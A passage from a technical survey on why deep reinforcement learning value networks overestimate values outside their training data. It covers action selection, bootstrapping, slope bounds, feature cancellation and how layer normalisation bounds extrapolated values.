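This phase is short in supervised regression, because the average error soon reaches zero, but bootstrapping prolongs it. If every step gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, but the first target is only 1. Even if training fits each set of targets completely before computing the next, the estimates take 230 rounds to reach 90, and every error until then is positive.

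After that, the errors have mixed signs and partly cancel. Distant values then respond mainly to whether the errors are higher at the outer data points than at the inner ones. For example, a straight line f(x) = wx + b might have an error of −1 at x = 1 and +1 at x = 2. These errors average to zero, but an update on both points makes the line steeper, which moves the prediction at x = 10 five times as much as the prediction at x = 2. The kernel describes how training arrived at the edge slope, so the two don't contribute separately to the final estimate.

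### How choosing the highest estimate selects rising trends

Even if trends rise in some directions and fall in others, the errors don't average out, because the agent favors the actions with the highest estimated values. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers the favorable case where the error at each state-action pair averages zero, and points out that the error's spread may be far larger for pairs that the dataset barely covers.

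Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0. The data cover one well, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other is unseen, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the higher of the two estimates averages about 2. Half the time, the unseen action has the higher estimate, which averages about 4. The other half, its estimate is too low, so the agent picks the familiar action and the error has no effect. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how bootstrapping then spreads the inflated maximum to the values of other states.

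*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this argument to Thrun and Schwartz, who in 1993 attributed overestimation in Q-learning to approximate value functions. They proved that if learning overestimates values by γc, Q-learning fails to find the best policy when γ > 1/(1 + c). With γ = 0.99, a c of just over 0.01 is enough. A standard remedy, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010, uses two estimates, one to pick an action and the other to value it. This works against independent errors but should work less well against a trend at the edge of the data, because two networks trained on the same data can both continue the same slope.

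When actions are continuous, an actor-critic method adjusts the policy network in the direction that raises the estimated value, instead of comparing actions from a list. Where the estimate is linear in the action, this search continues to the limit of the permitted range, because a linear function on a box has its maximum at a corner. Even if the estimate falls along an action dimension on one side of the data, it may rise on the other side, and the search will move that way.

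An upward trend in value at the edge of the data in just one action dimension is enough to take the action outside the data, so the risk grows with the number of dimensions. If each dimension independently had a 10% chance of such a trend, the chance of at least one would be 27% on Hopper, a simulated robot with three action dimensions, and 92% on a simulated hand with 24.

#### Measurements of the chosen actions

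In runs on D4RL robot tasks where values diverged, Yue and colleagues divided the length of the policy's action vector by the length at the border of the action range. The ratio was close to 1 for the policy's actions and clearly lower for the actions in the datasets. The policy's actions were also used to compute the targets, so self-excitation was involved as well as the shape of the network. The experiment can't show whether the policy would move to the border without that feedback.

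*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* reports a measurement that largely separates the two. The researchers trained the Q-network by offline SARSA, so actions chosen by a policy could not inflate the targets, and then derived a policy that maximises the learned Q-function. The table gives the average length of the action vector as a share of the maximum possible length, over five runs without layer normalisation.

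| Dataset | Recorded actions | Actions that maximise Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Simulated hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Ant robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Ant robot in a very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

For comparison, an action drawn at random from the whole range has a ratio of about 0.57. If the limit is 1, a ratio of 0.95 means the average squared entry is 0.90, so most entries must be at or near their limits.

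An ordinary fit to recorded actions, followed by a search for the maximum, is therefore enough to select actions near the boundary, even if the values don't diverge. The measurement doesn't include the returns of the chosen actions, and full force is sometimes the right action for a robot. But the best action is very unlikely to be close to the limit in nearly every state of four such different datasets, especially as the policies that collected the data acted more moderately.

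### When rewards are negative

An unvisited state can also look attractive without an upward slope. For example, if a robot receives −1 at every step until it reaches a goal, and γ = 0.99, a state n steps from the goal has a value of −100(1 − 0.99ⁿ). This is −9.6 at 10 steps, −63 at 100 steps and −95 at 300 steps. A dead end has a value of −100 because the penalties never stop.

If no recording includes the dead end and the network returns 0 for it, the dead end gets the same value as the goal. The dead end also looks too good if its estimate drifts to the average of the data, as predictions did in the image experiments of Kang and colleagues. With an average of −60, it looks better than every state more than 91 steps from the goal. If the robot earned +1 per step instead, an estimate of 0 would make the unvisited state look worse than any recorded one.

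Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) use this effect in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. If a task never ends, adding a constant b to every reward adds b/(1 − γ) to every true value and leaves the best policy the same, but the network's initial outputs stay near zero. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward therefore has the same effect as starting with estimates that are 100 too high, and adding 1 has the same effect as starting with estimates that are 100 too low.

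They tested this offline with CQL and with BCQ, which Fujimoto and colleagues designed to counter extrapolation error. A positive shift improved performance and a negative shift reduced it. In an online gridworld whose only reward was in the far corner, a negative shift helped Q-learning find the goal faster than a standard bonus for rarely visited states did. Both results fit the idea that unvisited inputs keep values near zero, although those values were not measured in either experiment. The offline result may also have another explanation, because in tasks where a fall ends the episode, a positive shift rewards the robot for staying upright, which changes the task as well as the bias.

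The kernel map seems to predict the opposite. If negative rewards push the recorded values down and distant values fall even faster, unvisited inputs should look bad. Which of the two happens depends on whether the distant input switches on the same units as the data:

| Rewards | Distant input that uses the same units | Distant input that uses few of them |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | rises above the recorded values | stays near zero, below them |
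| Negative | falls below the recorded values | stays near zero, above them |

The table describes tendencies during the early phase, when the errors share a sign. These tendencies can be unreliable in a particular network, as a small experiment in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) shows. The researchers set the output bias of ten networks to 3, so that each began with high predictions everywhere, and trained them on the same few points. Between and beyond those points, the ten networks' predictions differed dramatically. Rashid and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict whether the estimate for an unvisited state-action pair will be too high or too low. Their exploration method therefore adds a separate bonus that shrinks with the number of visits, rather than relying on the network for optimism.

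That conclusion is fair for gaps in the data and for directions the data don't cover, where the random starting weights still matter. It is too strong for inputs far along a direction in which the data show a clear trend, because the sign there usually follows the slope.

### From unseen actions to unvisited states

A Q-network for robot control receives the state and the action as one list of numbers. Its architecture doesn't distinguish a joint velocity from a motor command, so the linear tail and the kernel apply to both in the same way. But most measurements so far concern actions, and there are reasons not to assume the findings apply directly to states.

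Unvisited states and actions differ most in the selection effect. An agent can pick any permitted action, but it can reach a state only through the dynamics of its environment, so it can search for states with rising value estimates only when it acts or plans with a model. Action ranges also have fixed limits, often −1 and 1, and recorded actions cover much of that range, whereas positions and velocities can go many times further outside the data. In networks for games, each action has its own output weights, so an unseen screen is a distant input but an unseen action is not.

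#### A direct measurement in a video game

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) measured values at states that an agent could never have visited. They rebuilt Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player avoids five enemies and earns points for crossing each line segment of a grid for the first time. Their version let them edit the game's state directly. They removed up to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already crossed, or started the player somewhere else. They also placed the agent in states that it could have reached but normally didn't, which came from four human players' games, other agents' games, or 10 or 20 random moves.

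For each state, they calculated the network's estimate minus the return the agent then collected. In the unmodified game, these differences were small and roughly symmetric around zero. In the altered and unfamiliar states, the network always overestimated, even though the agent used separate networks to choose and value actions, similar to van Hasselt's remedy. The overestimates were largest where the agent played worst. With some segments already marked, or with a new starting position, it often stood still until an enemy caught it.

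This is direct evidence of overvaluation at unvisited states, and the researchers chose the states, so the agent didn't select them for their high estimates. But the comparison is biased towards finding overvaluation. The true value here is the return of the agent's own policy, and Amidar has no negative rewards. When an agent freezes and earns almost nothing, any clearly positive estimate is too high, even if it would be accurate for a competent player. An estimate that stayed at the level of similar familiar states would therefore also be too high. The network also processed images with convolutional layers, and the edits changed only small parts of the screen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that values rise linearly away from familiar states.

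Witty and colleagues compared the last hidden layer's output in the altered states with its output during training. The states where the agent failed worst were furthest from the training data in that feature space.

#### States that a policy seeks out

The selection effect returns when a model lets the agent choose its states. Sims and colleagues showed this on a plane where each action moves the agent. They trained the agent on simulated 10-step paths starting in a central square, but a full episode lasted 30 steps. As a result, some outer states supplied targets but never received an update.

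Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to steer toward states and actions it hadn't tried, and after about 160 rounds it reached the uncorrected outer states. Values grew without limit, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the reward. When the researchers inserted correct values only at the outer states, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task. This is the clearest evidence that false values at states, not only at actions, can ruin a policy.

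The policy's arbitrary destination also suggests that some outer states were overvalued at the start and others undervalued. If all of them had been overvalued, the policy would have had no particular reason to choose that one. Separate value networks disagreed much more about the outer states than about the others, as they would if the errors were random and of both signs. Searching for high values then selects the states with positive errors.

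Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) studied a related failure in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*. In Dyna, an agent trains on both real steps and steps simulated by a learned model. An imperfect model can generate states that don't exist, and their values, which they call *hallucinated values*, are set only by initialisation and generalisation. In an environment built to provoke the problem, planning methods that bootstrapped from simulated states failed when the model was imperfect, but a method that simulated backwards, and so bootstrapped only from real states, did not fail. The researchers saw the same pattern in three standard tasks, but acknowledge that hallucinated values are hard to measure directly.

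The remaining evidence comes from fixes for falsely high values. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (2022) used a learned state value to guide a simulated robot in a kitchen, where such errors could draw it towards unfamiliar states. The robot solved the task consistently with either of two fixes. One added a reward for staying close to the demonstrations. The other defined the value as 1 − ‖φ(s)‖, where ‖φ(s)‖ is the feature norm, so feature growth outside the data can only make a state less attractive.

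Chen and Yan (2023) observe in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that earlier conservative methods focused on Q-functions. Chen and Yan instead penalised the values of states sampled around the dataset, and their agents outperformed conservative Q-learning methods on D4RL robot tasks. The better scores show that lowering those values was useful, but not how many of them had been too high.

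## How large can the spurious value become?

The trend at the edge of the data largely determines whether a distant estimate is too high or too low. The size of the error depends on how far the input lies from the data, how steeply the estimate changes over that distance, and how often training feeds the estimate back into its targets.

### Distance and slope

Let x be an input at the edge of the data, v a direction of length 1 that points outwards, and h the distance travelled. If the network continues in a straight line, then

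$$Q(x+hv)\approx Q(x)+\beta h$$

where β is the outgoing slope. Xu and colleagues proved that the slope settles to a constant far out, and their experiments make the straight line a reasonable approximation closer in. The spurious part is βh minus the true change in value over the same distance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value exceeds 100. An estimate of 60 at the edge with a slope of 2 passes that limit 20 units out. At 100 units it is 260, which is at least 160 too high.

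Actions can't be that far from the data because their range is bounded. If each of n action dimensions runs from −1 to 1, two actions are at most 2√n apart, which is 3.5 for Hopper's three dimensions and 9.8 for the simulated hand's 24. A very large false value at an action therefore requires a steep slope or errors that build up through repeated bootstrapping, whereas a state can have one simply because it is far from the data.

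When an agent searches for high value estimates, overestimation increases with distance from the data. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of using a value network's gradient to improve a proposed action. The variant that relied on gradients outside the data's distribution reached the highest Q-values and chose the actions furthest from the dataset, but those actions didn't perform well.

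### An upper limit on the slope

The weights limit how steep the line can be. A ReLU never lengthens a vector, so only the weight matrices can. The *spectral norm* of a matrix W, written σ(W), is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector, and equals its largest singular value. For a network with hidden-layer matrices W₁ to W_{L−1} and output weights w,

$$|\beta|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\sigma(W_{L-1})\cdots\sigma(W_1)$$

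*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) gives this bound for value networks, with an extra factor for activation functions whose slope can exceed 1. *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) uses the same reasoning to limit the slope by keeping every layer's spectral norm at or below 1.

The bound can be far above the true slope, because the next layer may give little weight to the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose the hidden layer multiplies the first input by 10 and the second by 0.1, and w = (0.01, 1). The bound is about 10, but with both units on, the value is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, whose steepest slope is 0.14. Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) note in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that finding the exact maximum slope of a network is NP-hard.

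One study measured slopes at visited states. It trained 2,400 agents on small versions of Atari games, with and without a limit on the spectral norm of some layers, and recorded the largest gradient of the value with respect to the state over 100,000 steps of play. Limiting some layers often made the network steeper than the unrestricted version, which is possible because the remaining layers can grow. Limiting every layer hurt performance. A value function sometimes has to be steep, as in Pong, where a tiny difference in the paddle's position decides whether the player loses the point, so a low limit on the slope can rule out correct values as well as spurious ones.

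### What happens when all the weights grow

The growth laws for diverging values relied on a scaling rule that also applies to slopes. In a network without biases, multiplying every weight by a positive number c adds one factor of c at each of the L layers of weights, so

$$Q_{c\theta}(x)=c^L\,Q_\theta(x)$$

The same units stay on, so every slope also grows by a factor of cᴸ. Doubling the weights of a three-layer network makes its slopes eight times as steep, and a 10% increase makes them 33% steeper.

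Biases weaken this rule near the data but not far from it. Along a ray from the origin, the input grows while the biases stay fixed, so the final slope in direction v equals the output at v of the same network without biases. For the earlier example 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), removing the bias leaves ReLU(x), which outputs 1 at v = 1 and 0 at v = −1, matching the two tail slopes. Multiplying the weights by c therefore multiplies the final slope by exactly cᴸ, whatever the biases.

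But training keeps a network from scaling up freely. If a three-layer network correctly predicts 5 at a recorded state, doubling its weights changes the prediction to 40, and training will push it back down. Growing weights can steepen the tail in two main ways. The values at recorded states may grow too, as in the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues describe, or the effects of the extra weight may cancel out at recorded states but not elsewhere.

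### Large features that cancel on the data

The value is the sum of one contribution from each feature: Q = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ. Training on a recorded input constrains the sum but not the individual contributions. ReLU features are never negative, but output weights can be, so two large contributions can nearly cancel.

Two networks both return the correct value of 1 at a recorded input. The first has features φ = (10, 10) and output weights w = (1, −0.9), so its value is 10 − 9. The second has φ = (1, 1) and w = (0.55, 0.45), so its value is 0.55 + 0.45. In the table, the features of both networks change by the same proportions.

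| Change in the features | Value with large, cancelling contributions | Value with small contributions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| first feature doubles | 11 | 1.55 |
| first feature halves | −4 | 0.725 |
| both features double | 2 | 2 |

Doubling only the first feature raises the value by 10 in the first network and by 0.55 in the second. If both features double, the two networks give the same value, because the contributions keep their proportions and still cancel. The danger therefore comes from inputs that change the relative sizes of the features, and the resulting error can be positive or negative.

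The sum of the contributions' absolute sizes, Σ|wᵢφᵢ|, determines how far the value can move when the features change. It is 19 in the first network and 1 in the second, so if each feature can change by up to 10%, the first value can move by up to 1.9 and the second by up to 0.1. Long feature vectors alone don't make the value this sensitive. A network with φ = (10, 10) and w = (0.055, 0.045) has a feature vector as long as the first network's, but its value responds to these percentage changes exactly as the second network's does.

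Training data can prevent the problem if the features vary separately. Suppose instead that the two features are equal throughout the data and the correct value is a tenth of either one. Any output weights that add up to 0.1 then fit perfectly, including (0.05, 0.05), (1, −0.9) and (100, −99.9). At an unvisited input with features (20, 10), these three choices give values of 1.5, 11 and 1,001. The training loss is the same for all of them, so which weights the network learns depends on its initial weights and on how training proceeds.

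#### Does this happen in trained networks?

The link between large features and large spurious values rests on argument, and no published experiment seems to have measured it directly. Kumar and colleagues found that feature dot products rose while average values stayed stable. Cancellation could explain this, but so could shrinking output weights.

The closest test is in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024). They collected 1,000 transitions from a simulated robot finger, then trained on them for up to 100,000 updates without adding data. The value estimates at the recorded state-action pairs diverged. Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 made the estimates settle at a plausible level. Keeping the policy close to recorded actions made the divergence much smaller but didn't remove it.

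This is good evidence that feature length contributes to divergence. It doesn't test cancellation, because the unrestricted network's values were already wrong on the data, and cancellation concerns networks whose values are right on the data but wrong elsewhere. A direct test would be to train networks to equal accuracy on the same data, measure Σ|wᵢφᵢ| in each, and compare their errors at unvisited inputs whose true values are known.

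### Errors inside and outside the convex hull

Li and colleagues came closer to measuring errors at unvisited inputs in their 2022 corridor experiment. Positions ran from −10 to 10, and the reward for reaching position s′ was 1 − (s′ − 10)²/400, which rises from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right. They trained a Q-network for 10,000 steps on datasets of 200 transitions each, with γ = 0.9, and compared its estimates with returns from simulated episodes. Errors were low inside and near the convex hull of the data and grew farther away. The exact pattern varied with the random seed, but errors remained lower inside the hull than outside.

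However, the plots show relative error. At each state, Li and colleagues subtracted the smallest error of any action from every action's error, because larger true values near the goal produced larger errors there. If a network overvalued every action at an unvisited state by 30, the plot would show no error at that state. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which actions a network overvalues relative to others, but weak evidence about how much it overvalues a state as a whole.

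#### What the distance theorem bounds

Their Theorem 1 limits how much the estimate can change between an input x and the nearest recorded input x_D. If d is the distance between the two, then

$$|Q(x)-Q(x_D)|\le C_1\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x_D\|)}\,\sqrt d+2d\right)$$

where C₁ doesn't depend on x. If C₁ = 1, the nearest recorded input has length 1 and x lies further from the origin, the bound is 0.12 at a distance of 0.01, 3 at a distance of 1 and 210 at a distance of 100. The square root dominates close to the data and the linear term dominates far away, which is compatible with a linear tail.

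The theorem assumes an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network in the tangent-kernel regime. Such a network computes Q(x) = Φ(x)·b, where Φ(x) is a fixed list of features and training finds the shortest coefficient vector b that fits the targets. The proof combines a known limit on how fast Φ changes with a limit on the size of b. It uses the largest entry of b where it should use the length of b, but the bound holds if C₁ is that length.

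If every target becomes ten times as large, b and C₁ do too. The theorem treats the targets as fixed while the network fits them, so it doesn't limit what happens when bootstrapping raises the targets in the next round.

The theorem gives an upper bound, not a typical error, and the estimate may change by much less or not at all. The bound applies to the difference between two estimates, so it doesn't limit the error if the estimate at the nearest recorded input is already wrong or if the true value changes between the two inputs. It also depends on distance, not on whether x lies inside the hull. The bound can be looser in the middle of a large hole in the data than just outside the hull, so the theorem only partly explains why errors stayed low in holes.

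*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* (Yao, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to a band around the hull. The band's width can be set to the largest distance from any point in the hull to the nearest recorded input. The same maximum distance then applies in the band as in the holes, so a single finite limit covers both. Beyond the band, the bound keeps growing with distance. The paper calls the hull and the band safe, but the limit there can still be larger than any true value.

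Li and colleagues also checked the theorem on recordings of three simulated robots. They created inputs inside the hull by taking weighted averages of recorded ones, and inputs outside it by using negative weights or weights that didn't add up to 1. The largest changes in the estimate grew with distance from the data, and were smaller for inputs inside the hull than for most inputs outside it. This supports the form of the bound, but the measurements don't include the true values at these inputs, some of which may be physically impossible.

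Gaps in the data can still hurt performance. When Li and colleagues removed about a tenth of the data from critical passages in a maze, the scores of two standard offline methods fell by 84% to 100%. Scores for their own method, which lets the policy choose unrecorded actions if they are close to the data, fell by 48% to 60%.

### How targets multiply an error

In the corridor of the first section, the false value of 5 at (C, down) was 4 above the correct maximum, and the error shrank to 3.6 at (B, right) and 3.24 at (A, right). The total error is much larger if a new error enters at every step. This can happen because the maximum in each target favours overestimates, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2019 that errors at unfamiliar actions should be large because training never reduces them directly.

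Suppose that at every next state the chosen action's estimate is too high by 1, on top of any error already in the recorded values. If E is the error in the recorded values once training settles, then

$$E=\gamma(E+1),\qquad E=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

An error of 1 per step adds 9 to the value when γ = 0.9, 99 when γ = 0.99, and 199 when γ = 0.995. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error at γ = 0.99 is nearly as large as the whole range of possible values. A slope of 0.5 would produce an error of 1 at an action 2 units outside the data if the true value stayed level.

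*Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) writes the spurious value in the general case as (I − γP)⁻¹b, where b lists the new error at each state-action pair and P gives the probabilities of moving from one pair to the next. This equals b + γPb + γ²P²b + …, the expected discounted sum of errors along the future path, so pairs that lead to many errors receive more spurious value.

The same work derives a worst-case bound on the error caused by differences between how often next states occur in the dataset and their true probabilities. The bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² because the values of those next states can themselves be as large as 1/(1 − γ). With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a mismatch of one percentage point in the probabilities, the bound is 200. True values lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is no tighter than their full range.

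A large error doesn't always change the agent's decisions. If the values of recorded actions are all 99 too high and those of unseen actions are all 100 too high, the agent can wrongly prefer an unseen action only if it is worse by less than 1, because the shared 99 cancels. A shared error does matter when paths have different lengths. With γ = 0.99, an error of 1 in each target adds 9.5 to a path with 10 bootstrapped targets and 63 to a path with 100. A long detour can therefore look much better than a short route to the same goal.

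### When the error stays finite

The calculation above assumes that the new error stays at 1 however high the values rise. Each round of fitting then passes back only a fraction γ of the accumulated error, so the total levels off. With γ = 0.99, it levels off at 99 and covers half the distance to that limit in 69 rounds.

In a network, the new error may grow with the values. Scaling up all the weights multiplies the values and the slopes by the same factor, so the error at a fixed distance also grows by that factor. Overestimates can then produce larger overestimates, as in self-excitation.

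Suppose the chosen action's estimate is always higher than the correct next value by a fixed proportion κ of the current estimate there. If every step gives a reward of 1, the recorded value settles at

$$Q=1+\gamma(1+\kappa)Q,\qquad Q=\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1+\kappa)}$$

as long as γ(1 + κ) is below 1. Otherwise the values grow without limit. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 100, and the estimates compare as follows.

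| Overestimate per step | Value after 100 rounds | Value after 1,000 rounds | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 79 | 197 | 198 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 952 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 169 | about 1.75 million | no limit |

The one-weight example of divergence is an extreme case that corresponds to κ = 1.

During training, it can be hard to tell whether an error will eventually level off. The value never levels off with an overestimate of 2%, but it does with 1%. Even with 1%, the value is 952 after 1,000 rounds, already far above anything the rewards allow, and it keeps rising for thousands more rounds.

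## What does layer normalisation change outside the data?

A straight tail can carry a value estimate past anything the rewards allow, because the feature vector of a ReLU network keeps getting longer as the input moves away from the data. *Layer normalisation* stops that growth. It takes the d numbers that a layer computes for one input, subtracts their mean μ from each, and divides by their standard deviation σ:

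$$\psi(z)_i=\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In value networks, layer normalisation usually sits between a hidden layer's weighted sums and its ReLUs. If the weighted sums of four units are (1, 2, 3, 6), the mean is 3, the standard deviation is about 1.87, and the normalised outputs are about (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60). The sums (10, 20, 30, 60) give the same result, because the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold.

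The squares of the normalised outputs add up to almost exactly d, so the vector has length √d (here 2) for practically every input. The output can still depend on the input's size, but only relative to the layer's biases. In the toy network of the first section, which has zero biases, the inputs (3, 4) and (6, 8) would get the same value.

### A ceiling on the value

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, derived a limit on the value from this fixed length. They trained agents on batches that were half old recordings and half new experience. On complex tasks the value estimates diverged, and layer normalisation in the value network stopped the divergence. If ψ is the normalised vector in the last hidden layer, then

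$$|Q|=|w\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\psi)|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|\mathrm{ReLU}(\psi)\|\;\le\;\|w\|\,\|\psi\|\;\le\;C\,\|w\|$$

The first inequality holds because a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. The second holds because ReLU only replaces negative entries with zeros.

Ball and colleagues give the limit as ‖w‖, which means C = 1. That is correct only if the layer divides its normalised outputs by √d. With the standard formula, C is √d, or 16 for a layer of 256 units. Most implementations also multiply each normalised output by a learned gain and add a learned shift. C is then at most the largest gain times √d, plus the length of the shift vector. A bias on the output layer adds its absolute value to the limit.

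The limit applies to every input, including states arbitrarily far from the data, but it can rise during training because w, the gains and the shifts can all grow. It must also be at least as high as the largest correct value. If some recorded state is worth 100, a network with 256 units and no gains or output bias needs a ‖w‖ of at least 6.25 to fit it. The limit is then at least 100 everywhere, even if nearly all other recorded values are around 20. Ball and colleagues argue that estimates outside the data are unlikely to be much greater than those inside it, but the inequality doesn't establish that, because estimates inside the data can be far below the limit. In the previous section's example of cancelling contributions, φ = (10, 10) and w = (1, −0.9) gave a value of 1, while the product of the two lengths is about 19.

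Normalisation weakens the effect of growing weights. In a three-layer network without biases or normalisation, doubling all the weights multiplies every value by eight. If every hidden layer is normalised and has no learned gains or shifts, doubling the hidden weights and biases doesn't change the values, so doubling the weights and biases in every layer only doubles them.

### From a straight line to a plateau

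Suppose an input moves away from x in the direction v. After a distance t, the first hidden layer's sums are Wx + b + tWv. The part that grows with t eventually swamps the rest, and since normalisation ignores overall size,

$$\psi(Wx+b+tWv)\;\to\;\psi(Wv)\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The normalised layer approaches a fixed vector that depends on the direction but not on the starting point. The layers after it therefore approach a fixed output, and the value levels off. The remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. The only exception is a direction that changes all the sums equally, where subtracting the mean removes the change and the value stays constant.

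For example, suppose a layer has three units that compute x, 1 and 0, and the value is the first unit's output after ReLU.

| x | Value without normalisation | Value with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.41 |

Ball and colleagues illustrated the difference with the cone-shaped regression described earlier, in which the training points fill a disc of radius 0.5. They fitted a two-layer ReLU network with and without layer normalisation. Outside the disc, the plain network's predictions kept increasing, while the normalised network's stayed bounded.

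Since the cone keeps rising outside the data, the experiment shows that layer normalisation changes how the network extrapolates but doesn't make it more accurate. A plain network continues the trend at the edge of the data, while a normalised one eventually stops following it. Normalised extrapolation suits value networks better because discounted values, unlike distances, have an upper limit.

### Updates that stay local

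The plateau also changes how an update at one input affects others. Yue and colleagues mapped the kernel for a plain network and found that it was largest far from the updated point. With layer normalisation, it peaked at that point and decreased with distance.

They also show that for a two-layer network with layer normalisation, the kernel between x and x + λv stays below a constant however large λ becomes. The kernel sums contributions from three groups of parameters. The gradient for the output weights is the feature vector, which has a limited length. The gradient for a hidden weight is the input multiplied by the sensitivity of the value to that unit's sum. The input grows with λ, but the sensitivity shrinks like 1/λ, because a change of 1 matters less to a sum of 1,000 than to a sum of 10, so their product approaches a constant. The gradient for a hidden bias isn't multiplied by the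 input, so it goes to zero.

Smaller kernel entries lower the upper bound on the eigenvalue that indicates self-excitation. But divergence depends on the eigenvalue's sign, which a positive upper bound doesn't determine, so Yue and colleagues call this part an intuitive explanation and not a rigorous proof. Even in a normalised layer, feature vectors can differ in length, because ReLU removes a different share of each. With d units, the length after ReLU can be anywhere between 1 and √(d − 1). An action missing from the data could therefore still have a longer feature vector than a recorded one, which is the condition for divergence in the one-weight example.

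### A proof of convergence

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, prove that normalisation together with an L2 penalty, which pulls weights towards zero, can guarantee convergence. They ask what happens to the average TD update if the weights shift slightly in some direction v. If the update always changes in a way that pushes against the shift, training converges. Without a penalty, two quantities decide this. One comes from the curvature of the network, and Gallici and colleagues show that it vanishes as the normalised layer gets wider. The other is

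$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\nabla Q(x'))\,(v\cdot\nabla Q(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(v\cdot\nabla Q(x))^2\big]$$

and it compares how far the shift moves the targets with how far it moves the estimates. Training is stable if the sum of the two quantities is negative for every v. In the one-weight example, the second quantity is the same 0.8 that made the values diverge.

Write a for v·∇Q(x′) and b for v·∇Q(x). Whatever b is,

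$$\gamma ab-b^2\;\le\;\Big(\frac{\gamma a}{2}\Big)^2$$

so a limit on a, the movement at the next pair, is enough to limit the whole expression. Layer normalisation supplies that limit for the output weights, regardless of which policy collected the data. Gallici and colleagues define the operation with an extra factor of 1/√k for a layer of k units, so the feature vector has a length of at most 1. For an activation function whose slope never exceeds 1, the expression is then at most γ²/4 times the squared length of v, plus a term for the hidden weights that shrinks as 1/k. A penalty on the output weights slightly stronger than γ²/4, with a small one on the hidden weights, makes the total negative once the layer is wide enough.

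This result is stronger than the kernel argument, but its proof requires smooth activation functions, so it doesn't formally cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The weights must also stay within a bounded set, and the theorem gives no minimum width for the layer. The required penalty depends on how the layer is scaled. With standard normalisation, the features are √k times as long, and the same calculation gives a penalty k times as strong.

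Penalties distort the values that training converges to. Suppose a single transition has a feature vector of length 1 and ends the episode with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of γ²/4 ≈ 0.245 makes the estimate settle at 1/1.245 ≈ 0.80 instead of 1. Gallici and colleagues acknowledge that a large penalty pulls the solution towards zero, and recommend adding a penalty only where normalisation alone fails. They also note that converging to a TD solution doesn't guarantee correct values.

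In Gallici and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made little difference. Normalisation and a small penalty together stabilised Baird's counterexample, a 1995 example of divergence, but most of the effect came from normalisation. Yue and colleagues had also made a linear value function converge on this problem by normalising its inputs. In all the other environments Gallici and colleagues tried, including 57 Atari games, normalisation was enough without a penalty, a target network or a large store of past experience. However, those agents kept collecting new data, so their results provide little evidence about offline training.

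### Layer normalisation against its alternatives

Yue and colleagues compared layer normalisation with weight normalisation, batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay in offline training. *Weight normalisation*, which they applied to the output layer, separates a weight vector's length from its direction. *Batch normalisation* rescales each unit using its mean and spread across a batch of inputs, whereas layer normalisation uses all the units' outputs for one input. *Dropout* switches off random units during training. The baseline for the divergence test was TD3, a standard actor-critic method, trained on recordings of a walking robot with no delay in the target network. A second test used two AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must cross a maze and gets a reward only at the goal. Its baseline was diffusion Q-learning, which combines a flexible policy network with a term that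 keeps the policy near the recorded actions.

| Technique | Behaviour on the walking task | Scores in the two large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | values diverge | 1.6 and 4.4 |
| Layer normalisation | stable values, low SEEM | 72.7 and 66.5 |
| Weight normalisation | slight divergence | 35.0 and 42.5 |
| Batch normalisation | SEEM low at first, then rising; values oscillate | 1.0 and 2.1 |
| Dropout | similar to no technique | – |
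| Weight decay | similar to no technique | – |

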